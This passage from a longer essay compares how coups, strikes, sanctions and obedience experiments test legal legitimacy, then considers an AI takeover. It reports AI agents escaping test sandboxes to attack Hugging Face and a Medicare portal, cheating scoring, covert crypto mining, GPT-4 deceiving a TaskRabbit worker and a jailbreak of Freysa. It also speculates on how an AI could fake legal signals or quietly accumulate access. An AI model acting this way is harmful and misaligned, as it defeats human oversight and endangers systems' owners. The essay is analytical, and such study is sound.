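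After Myanmar's 2021 coup, many state employees joined lawmakers in defying the junta. Doctors stopped work within a day or two, and teachers, railway workers, bank staff and ministry clerks joined them. The opposition estimated that about 400,000 people went on strike. Banks closed for weeks, cash ran short, and many hospitals and schools could not operate. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021. The junta dismissed strikers, evicted them from government housing and arrested some, but many still did not return to work.

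More officials refused to cooperate than in the resistance to Kapp. This did not remove the generals, because they did not depend on most of the people who refused. A junta willing to leave children untaught can survive without teachers, but it could not have survived without soldiers. Although thousands of soldiers and police deserted, no large unit changed sides. Many troops lived on bases with their families, cut off from other people and exposed to reprisals. The army also had its own businesses, and natural gas exports kept bringing in foreign currency.

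After their 2021 coup, Myanmar's generals lost much of the countryside to armed resistance and ethnic armies, and in 2024 they introduced conscription to get more men. They were still in power in December 2025, when they began holding elections without the party that had won in 2020. They evidently thought some legal form was worth having even after nearly five years of ruling by force.

Legality and belief in the elected government explain the strikers' refusal reasonably well. They lost their salaries and homes for a cause that soon looked unlikely to win, so expecting victory is unlikely to have been their main reason. The soldiers' loyalty explains the outcome. Much of the civil service was as dispensable to the army as the receptionists in the 1,000-post example.

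### Afghanistan since 2021: control without the reserves

The Afghan republic had a constitution, an internationally recognised president and an army of about 300,000 men on paper. The Taliban, a smaller force, took their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August, after President Ashraf Ghani had fled. American troops were leaving, and many Afghan soldiers had gone unpaid. Local commanders were accepting offers of money and amnesty, and each surrender made the next garrison more pessimistic.

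On 17 August 2021, Afghanistan's vice-president, Amrullah Saleh, declared that the constitution made him caretaker president. He was probably right, but by then few Afghans doubted that the Taliban would win. Few armed Afghans acted on his announcement, and the Panjshir valley, where he held out, fell within three weeks.

The law was more effective in New York, where Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank. The United States froze the money on the day Kabul fell or soon after. In February 2022 President Joe Biden set aside half for the benefit of the Afghan people and left the rest in place while relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 pursued claims against it. A federal judge rejected those claims a year later. He reasoned that using the central bank's money to pay the Taliban's debts to the families would imply that the Taliban were Afghanistan's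 lawful government, which only the president could decide. Non-recognition therefore kept the money from both the Taliban and their creditors.

Like Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia, the Taliban had the central bank's building and most of its employees. But the Taliban could not access an account that foreigners administered. They still governed, collecting customs duties and taxes and telling many male officials to keep working, while excluding most women. Russia became the first state to recognise their government in July 2025, almost four years after it took power.

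Afghanistan's economy shrank by about a quarter over two years. The freeze on its reserves contributed, but so did the sudden loss of most foreign aid, which had paid for roughly three-quarters of public spending. Ordinary Afghans suffered much of the harm. The Taliban could not get the reserves because the people who controlled them were beyond its power and followed American law. That law had no comparable effect on people the Taliban could threaten with force.

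### Coups as coordination among soldiers

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 removed the government for at least a week.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) examines why some coups succeed and others fail. He assembled data on about 470 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. He argues that a coup is usually a coordination game. Most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and ending up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect their colleagues to join. One common competing theory treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and another treats it as an election, in which officers support the side they prefer.

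A plotter therefore has to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". That is why plotters rush to the radio station. In Ghana in April 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men captured the station, announced that the army had taken over and came close to toppling the government. According to Singh, the most useful broadcasts present the coup as finished and unopposed, which matters more than arguing about the government's faults.

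His figures on rank fit this account. About two-thirds of attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with about four in ten from the middle ranks and fewer than a third from the bottom. Generals can call meetings and use official channels to tell other units what is happening. But senior officers also command more troops and have more legal authority, so the pattern alone does not show that expectations caused the difference.

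Spain's failed coup of February 1981 shows how a statement from a legal authority can help military commanders coordinate. Around 200 armed Civil Guards held parliament hostage, and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform after one in the morning to say that he had ordered them to uphold the constitution. The coup collapsed within hours. The king's legal authority as commander-in-chief let him send a message that someone without his office could not have sent, and broadcasting it let each commander know that the others had heard it too.

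### Nonviolent campaigns and their falling success rate

Singh studied people who already had weapons, whereas Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to higher participation in nonviolent campaigns. Strikes and boycotts are open to people who would never join an armed group, and a large and varied movement is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces stopped obeying orders.

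Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since the 1990s, though they still succeed more often than violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth examined 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached about 65% in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent campaigns.

Chenoweth points to changes in both movements and governments. The largest events of 1990s campaigns drew an average of 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% in the 2010s. Recent movements have relied more on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a ruler than strikes do. Organising online helps them gather a crowd quickly but also exposes them to surveillance and disinformation. Meanwhile, governments have learned from one another how to divide and outlast protesters.

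These figures measure mass refusal, and concern about legality is only one possible cause of it. Many of the campaigns opposed governments that were lawful under their own constitutions. The figures support the claim that rulers depend on people, but the recent decline suggests that this dependence gives people less power than it once did, even before machines replace them.

### Recognition and sanctions

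Foreign governments also send legal signals, by recognising a new regime or refusing to. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, examined successful coups from 1950 to 2011 and found that reactions at home and abroad helped predict how long the new rulers stayed in power. They argue, much as Singh does, that soldiers, officials and business people who are unsure whether a junta will survive look at who is willing to deal with it.

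Outside pressure may also influence what coup leaders do. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most in the following years led to competitive elections within five years. Countries that depended on Western aid were more likely to hold these elections. The pressure seems to have worked because the new rulers needed the aid and donors no longer had a Cold War reason to give it unconditionally.

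Many coup leaders have stayed in power despite foreign non-recognition or sanctions. No foreign government recognised the regime that took over Honduras in June 2009, yet its leader stayed in office until an elected successor replaced him the next January. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, neighbouring states closed their borders, cut off electricity and threatened to invade. They lifted most of the sanctions seven months later, even though he had not returned to power.

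Researchers disagree sharply about how often sanctions work. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in about a third of the cases they studied, and slightly less often when the aim was to change a regime. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded. Neither figure isolates the effect of legal recognition, because sanctions also stop goods and money directly.

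### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Datasets on coups omit coups that nobody attempted. Plotters who expect officials to refuse to cooperate may give up before doing anything a researcher could count. A hypothetical example with 100 groups of plotters shows how misleading this omission can be.

| | Officials would refuse | Officials would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of plotters | 50 | 50 |
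| Attempts | 5 | 40 |
| Successful coups | 3 | 24 |
| Success rate of attempts | 60% | 60% |

Officials' respect for law prevented most of the coups. A researcher who looked only at attempts would conclude that it made no difference, because the few plotters who went ahead despite it had some unusual advantage, such as control of the capital's only armoured unit, and so succeeded as often as other plotters.

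The data on civil resistance probably have the opposite bias. Chenoweth and Stephan's campaigns needed at least 1,000 participants to qualify, so movements that the police crushed in their first week are missing. People may also choose nonviolence where they already think the government is weak. Studies of recognition have a further problem, because foreign ministries try to predict who will last before they decide whom to recognise. If an unrecognised regime falls early, the lack of recognition may have contributed, or foreign governments may have withheld it because they expected the regime to fall.

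When the lawful side is also expected to win, it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the law or to the expected victory. A soldier may refuse an order because it is illegal, or because its illegality makes it likely that other soldiers will refuse and that the ruler will fall. Soldiers with either motive would tell a court that they refused because the order was illegal, so their testimony doesn't reveal which motive they had. The most informative people are those who followed the law when the lawful side seemed likely to lose, and those who changed their behaviour when power shifted but the law did not.

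Some people will refuse on principle, and others only if they think the usurper might lose. Brecht belongs to the first group, as do many of Myanmar's strikers. Schlegelberger belongs to the second, since the principle he had defended on 7 March was just as valid two weeks later. The South Korean bodyguards are harder to classify, because the legal position was already clear enough at the first attempted arrest, but the threat of punishment was more believable at the second. These cases cannot show how many people fall into each group, and the proportions probably differ between countries and professions.

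### From human usurpers to an AI

Every usurper in these cases, even the most secure, needed human soldiers and clerks. The Taliban had fighters who believed in their cause, and Myanmar's generals had troops who stayed on their bases and obeyed. None had anything like a decisive strategic advantage, and all faced stronger foreign states. The history is therefore good evidence only about an AI that still depends on people.

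Who refuses can matter more than how many refuse, as with the five transformer engineers. Officials, bank staff and strikers defeated Kapp in five days because he could not govern without them and had little time to replace them. Myanmar's generals outlasted a larger refusal because they were willing to govern badly. An AI that cared only about its data centres might tolerate the collapse of schools, courts and hospitals even more easily. But it might need electricity and spare parts more urgently than a junta does, so a strike by a few thousand grid workers could hurt it more than one by 400,000 civil servants.

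Legal recognition should still affect control of assets that other people hold. The Afghan reserves stayed frozen because the Taliban could not reach their custodians. An AI with accounts or servers in several countries could lose them in the same way, unless it could threaten, deceive or bypass the people and software in charge of them. An AI inside the payment system, for example, might not need the central bank signature that Kapp could not obtain.

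Singh's account of coups gives less support to the second position. If soldiers follow whichever side they expect to win, an AI that controlled television, telephones and official messages could convince them it would win more easily than a lieutenant with a radio station could. It could also block or fake a royal broadcast or news of a vote that might have rallied people against it. Brecht went out into the street and talked to colleagues he knew, and the South Korean lawmakers met in one room. In-person meetings like these may be among the hardest legal signals for an AI to fake.

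Some past seizures of power also failed partly because there were things the people carrying them out would not do. Ehrhardt would not rob a bank, Kapp would not turn the troops on the people of Berlin, and South Korean officers would not drag politicians out of parliament. Armed machines would have such limits only if someone had built them in.

In these cases, people could also tell when somebody was seizing power. Brecht knew from the hand grenades, and South Koreans heard it announced on television. An AI might instead acquire accounts, contracts and administrative access over several years, following instructions that looked lawful at each step. Officials would then have no clear moment to refuse, and their position would be closer to Schlegelberger's than to Brecht's.

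## Experiments and surveys on whom people obey

Past seizures of power rarely show whether a clerk or soldier refused because an order was illegal or because the person giving it looked likely to lose. Experimenters can separate these motives by holding pay and penalties fixed and changing only what the law says or who gives the order. They usually have to use small sums or imaginary disputes, so the differences between test conditions are more informative than the percentage of people who obey in any one condition.

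### Messages with nothing behind them

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) studied whether a message can change behaviour when nobody rewards or punishes people for following it. They recruited 103 undergraduates, eight of whom only delivered messages. The others played about nine rounds of Hawk/Dove, each against a different anonymous opponent. In this game, both players choose whether to insist or yield. If only one insists, that player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets $1, and if both insist, each loses $1.

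In some sessions, players first saw a message recommending that one of them insist and the other yield, which they were free to ignore. The message came from a spinner, a student chosen by lottery, or a student who had done well in a quiz about a recent election. Players who saw no message made the choice it would have recommended 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Players who saw one followed it 65% of the time when it came from the spinner, 74% when it came from the lottery winner, and 76% when it came from the quiz winner.

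Nobody thinks a spinner has a right to be obeyed, so it probably worked because each player expected the other to follow it. A court ruling would work the same way as a focal point. But an AI with no legitimacy could also influence people this way, by getting its own message in front of everyone first.

In a later paper, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), McAdams and Nadler replaced the spinner with a legal rule. They asked 361 adults to imagine a dispute with a stranger over a cat. Some participants were told that the law favoured the stranger but that neither the police nor the courts would act. In one version, if both people insisted on keeping the cat, both would lose it and it might be destroyed. Here, 44% insisted when there was no legal rule and 27% when the law was against them. In another version, insisting was the better choice whatever the stranger did, and the law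 made almost no difference (66% versus 64%).

The difference between the two versions of the cat dispute was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 92 law students negotiating an imaginary contract gave a clearer result. When both sides wanted a deal above all, a legal default that favoured the other side cut the share of students who insisted on their own terms from 72% to 42%. The share fell only from 90% to 78% when they preferred no deal to a bad one, and that drop could have been due to chance.

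The clerk's payoffs led to a similar conclusion, that a ruling matters most to people who could go either way. McAdams and Nadler add that the effect they found disappears if one side wants the prize so much, or expects to lose so little in a fight, that it would fight anyway. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could be in that position towards humanity, while its human staff were not. The experiments do not measure how many of those staff would stop work, since a Hawk/Dove player wants to do the opposite of what the opponent does, while a clerk deciding whether to strike wants to do what colleagues do.

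Many people also follow rules when they have nobody to coordinate with. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, people moved a circle across a screen while their payment fell every second. The stated rule was to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half their money, breaking the rule hurt nobody, and there was no penalty. Between 55% and 70% still waited. Such habits would help a court if its ruling were the only instruction people received, but they would help an AI just as much if it controlled which instructions people saw.

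### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted people as obedient if they continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of his 23 variations, including these:

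| Who gave the orders | Participants who went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Researcher at Yale University | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Researcher at Yale, with different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Researcher in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Apparent volunteer whom the researcher had put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Apparent volunteer who only suggested shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
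| Researcher who had left the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two researchers who contradicted each other | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Researcher at Yale, while two other apparent volunteers refused | 4 of 40 (10%) |

After changing the actors, Milgram got almost the same result at Yale as in Bridgeport, although the Bridgeport result is often taken as evidence that Yale's prestige increased obedience. When Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the variations, they found no reliable effect of the setting. They also doubted that a lack of legitimate authority explained why people disobeyed the volunteer who suggested shocks. A more likely reason is that he gave no firm orders, since more than half obeyed the volunteer whom the researcher had put in charge.

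In Milgram's experiments, conflicting orders and disobedient colleagues affected obedience more than prestige did. A court that ruled against an AI would be roughly like the second researcher, who told people to stop, and striking workers would be like the colleagues who refused. Both comparisons are loose, because Milgram's dissenters were in the same room as the participant and a court usually isn't. An AI giving orders remotely might also be obeyed less, as the researcher was when he left the room.

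In another variation, participants only read out the test words while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This result is less encouraging for anyone relying on people to refuse, because many of an AI's essential helpers would be similarly removed from the harm. A payment clerk, for example, may never see what the money buys.

Critics of Milgram's work note that recordings show the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed, and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that in 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed in the learner's pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. According to the British Psychological Society, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions and found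 that most participants doubted anyone had been seriously harmed. If so, the obedience rates exaggerate how many people would knowingly injure a stranger.

A recent study of Milgram's tapes casts doubt on the idea that people obeyed because they saw the experiment as legitimate science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined 136 sessions. Participants had to complete a sequence of five steps for each shock, such as reading the question and announcing the voltage. Those who went to the maximum broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who quit broke it in 30.6% of the sequences before they stopped. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone.

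The obedient participants therefore kept giving shocks even after the memory test had stopped making sense. The tapes do not show why, and panic could explain the mistakes just as well as indifference. But the result suggests that an AI might not need to keep up a convincing appearance of legality once people have started following its orders.

### Does legitimacy cause compliance?

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that people are more likely to obey authorities they see as legitimate. He asked 1,575 people in Chicago what they thought of the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had a right to be obeyed reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for their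 fear of punishment and their moral views. People were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair, whether or not they had got the result they wanted.

This evidence is correlational and relies on self-reported offences. The correlation may arise because law-abiding people think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had not yet established a causal link from fair treatment to perceived legitimacy and then to compliance.

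In *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), David Weisburd and colleagues report a randomised trial in 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Some officers received intensive training in treating people fairly and others did not. Recorded crime fell by about 14% more in the areas trained officers patrolled, but residents there did not regard the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may have reduced crime in some other way, or the surveys may have missed a change among the few people who commit most offences.

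Laboratory studies offer more direct evidence of cause. In an experiment reported in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015), players contributed to a common fund and an "authority" could punish one of them. The others could then help or hinder the punishment. When players could see how the authority made its decisions, they supported an authority on a fixed salary more than one that profited from the penalties. Secrecy reduced support for both kinds. An AI would therefore have a reason to look impartial and open, at least while it needed willing helpers.

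Whether people obey also depends on the content of the law. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found that people thought less of an authority that punished conduct they found acceptable, and became less willing to obey its laws. A court could lose support this way as easily as an AI could.

Courts benefit from their familiar symbols. In the national survey experiment reported in *Losing, but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson showed some Americans images of the robe, the gavel and the Supreme Court building. Among people who had known little about the court, the images strengthened the connection between supporting it as an institution and accepting decisions they disliked. But an AI could copy these images, and the people most affected by them might also be the least able to spot a false ruling.

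### Orders and advice from machines

People do not consistently obey machines more or less than they obey humans. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues asked 27 people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. When participants objected, a human or a small robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by the human continued to the end, compared with six of the 13 supervised by the robot.

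Ten years later, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński found no such gap in *Obedience to Robot* (2023). They repeated the early part of Milgram's procedure with 20 people taking orders from a humanoid robot and 20 from a human experimenter. In each group, 90% pressed all ten buttons. The groups in both studies were too small to be conclusive, and a robot in a university laboratory is also backed by the authority of the people who put it there.

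In four larger experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, 2023). This seems to be partly because participants attributed less of a mind to the AI.

Advice can be more effective than an order. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib and colleagues let people earn more money by lying about a die roll. Advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest, and it worked equally well whether a person or an AI had written it, even when participants were told that it came from an AI. Advice to be honest had no clear effect. An AI that needed a clerk to approve an improper payment might do better by offering a welcome excuse than by claiming authority.

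The helper may also be a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) compared how people and language models responded to instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely than people to obey instructions to be completely dishonest. Written safeguards reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but the result lends some support to the 1,000-post example, in which machines never refuse.

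### Opinions about AI in office

People's views on AI authority depend heavily on what they are asked. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of Americans in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI capable of experiences such as pain, but 69% supported a ban on creating it. Voters in the June 2026 poll that Brakel cites were much less supportive of rights, though the question did not ask them to assume the systems were sentient.

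People's opinion of an AI official also depends on how it behaves. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave reasons people could understand. An AI might therefore gain some legitimacy by following familiar procedures, without any change in its legal status.

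None of these surveys covered an AI that had taken office by force. They suggest that such an AI would start with little public support for its claim to rule. But the experiments on dishonest advice show that people can follow an AI without thinking it has any right to govern them.

### How much carries over to a takeover

Most participants in these studies risked a few dollars, an hour of discomfort, or nothing. A technician working for a hostile AI might risk prison or death. Higher stakes could make threats and rewards outweigh the small effect of a public message. They could also strengthen refusal, because people who ignore a traffic light rule may care a great deal about who commands the army.

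Participants in the studies also make a short, isolated decision. An AI's staff could talk to each other for weeks, learn from the first person who refused, and compare the AI's orders with the court's. The experiments therefore support the claim that legal signals can influence undecided people, but they cannot show how many people would be undecided during a takeover, or for how long.

### Knowing who gave the order

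To refuse an instruction because it comes from an AI, people have to know that it does. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a human and one with a machine, and then decide which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025) that listeners recognised a cloned voice as fake only about 60% of the time.

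In early 2024, criminals used this kind of technology on an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. The employee had been suspicious of a message asking for secret payments, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes, and transferred about $25 million. The employee believed the orders came from people entitled to give them, so the criminals did not have to make anyone accept an AI's authority.

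Requiring staff to confirm large payments in person would make this harder. But if staff know that anyone can fake a judge's voice or a court document, they may also dismiss a real ruling, especially if the AI tells them it is forged.

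## What deployed AI agents have done without legal standing

The criminals who defrauded Arup used AI to persuade a person to send money. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, can now send money themselves, and in 2026 some broke into strangers' computers. No AI can legally own money or machines, so these cases show how much an AI can do without legal ownership. The agents involved were all far weaker than one with a decisive strategic advantage would be.

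### Spending and trading in someone else's name

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to look for cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for about $31, including delivery, on the card saved in his grocery account. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should have asked him first. Operator did not need a card of its own, because the shop and the card company treated the order as Fowler's.

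In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser had an agent that could shop on Amazon through customers' accounts. The following March, a federal judge issued an order in Amazon's favor, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, but an appeals court soon paused it. Both companies argued about what Perplexity and its users were entitled to do, without addressing whether the agent had any rights of its own.

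Agents have traded with real money too. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Four lost money, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than 60% of its stake.

### Crypto wallets and hired hands

Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in it, so an agent that held the key might not need a bank. But Andy Ayrey controlled the wallet of Truth Terminal, a chatbot he created that has a social media account. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin. It then promoted a joke currency whose total market value passed $1 billion, and admirers sent it tokens.

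An AI agent called Freysa could release a pool of cryptocurrency, but its developers told it never to do so. They charged the public for each attempt to persuade it. In November 2024 somebody succeeded on the 482nd attempt and received about $47,000.

A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that, during training, an agent diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed the agent to do this or offered it anything. Security alerts exposed the mining.

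Agents have also got people to do jobs for them. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had supplied the account and carried out steps the model could not. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

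| Case | Practical control | Title | Cooperation the agent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | The agent, for one order | Fowler | The shop, the card company and OpenAI |
| Trading contest | The models, trade by trade | Nof1 | The exchange and the companies running the models |
| Truth Terminal's wallet | Ayrey | Ayrey, or whoever he held it for | Ayrey and people willing to buy the tokens |
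| Freysa's prize | The agent, for one decision | The organisers, until the payout | The organisers and the blockchain's operators |
| Cryptocurrency mining | The agent, until the alerts | The owner of the processors | Staff who did not know about the mining |
| Office shop | Claude over stock and prices, Anthropic over everything else | Anthropic | Andon Labs staff and suppliers |

Several of these agents controlled some money or hardware, but somebody else could end that control. The workers who helped them are weak evidence about whether people would help an AI take over, because none of them had a reason to refuse. The TaskRabbit worker did not know who the customer was, and Andon Labs was helping to run an experiment.

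### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the clearest case of agents taking control without permission, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

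OpenAI opened the records to three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, who defined self-sufficient AI. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR counted about 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to unreliable AI agents, so some of its figures are estimates.

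By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also used a machine that a customer had rented from another company, Modal. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, but over the next six days they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs.

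No legal title changed during these events, so Hugging Face still owned its data and OpenAI still had the right to its cluster. The agents had the kind of control that the AI in the data centre example has through its passwords, but for days rather than months.

The agents depended on OpenAI's own staff, who kept their computers running without understanding what the agents were doing. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, security staff removed the stolen access and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board the same day. No court ruling could have led these employees to refuse to help the agents, because they did not know they were helping them.

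The agents also depended on each other. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. In OpenAI's account, one agent held back from running unauthorised code until another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation even though its peer had no authority to give it. The agents had developed words for orders and objections, such as "hold" and "veto", but had no settled rule about who could give an order, so they lacked what Hart would call a rule of recognition.

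A few agents called the attack unethical and left the board, and others took destructive steps to stop private data from being transferred. The 1,000-post example is too pessimistic on this point because its machines never refuse, but the agents' refusals did not stop the attack.

By early 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and the attack slowed. METR does not know why the runs ended. The agents could not keep themselves running, but their discoveries stayed on the board for others to use.

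### Other intrusions

Following OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations after an error left test environments connected to the internet (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Two of the organisations had not noticed. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

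In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

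The Australian government owned the portal and kept control of it, so the agent gained access to files but not control of the system. The agent relied on OpenAI's computers to run and on the portal's staff not noticing. The public learned of the breach only in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems, and that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays within government too.

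### Suits and subpoenas

Authorities responded by pursuing the companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. At a press conference, he said that OpenAI was responsible and that people could not shift the blame onto machines (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

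Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 of them public. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

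The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total, about what METR estimates its six-day investigation used in computing credits. A court could also count violations by the number of people misled, or in some other way. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost the company far more.

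The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened its own inquiry and in October subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day of the company's pitch for a stock market listing. The timing shows why a company is a useful target for regulators. It needs investors, and its executives can go to prison if they defy a court, while the agents had neither investors nor executives.

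Criminal law is less settled. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, note that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI caused the intrusion. They think prosecutors could argue that a company was reckless if it disabled safeguards and left a capable model with a route to the internet. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a program that spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But the Act's recklessness clause still requires intentional access, and recklessness applies only to the resulting damage. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says its agents took actions that no human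 directed.

### Why the law goes through companies

A court order needs a recipient who can understand it, can carry it out and has something to lose. OpenAI meets all three conditions. It could stop the test runs and quarantine the model mainly responsible, which it did before California sued. An agent might understand an order, but it has no property to lose, and nobody knows whether a penalty would deter it.

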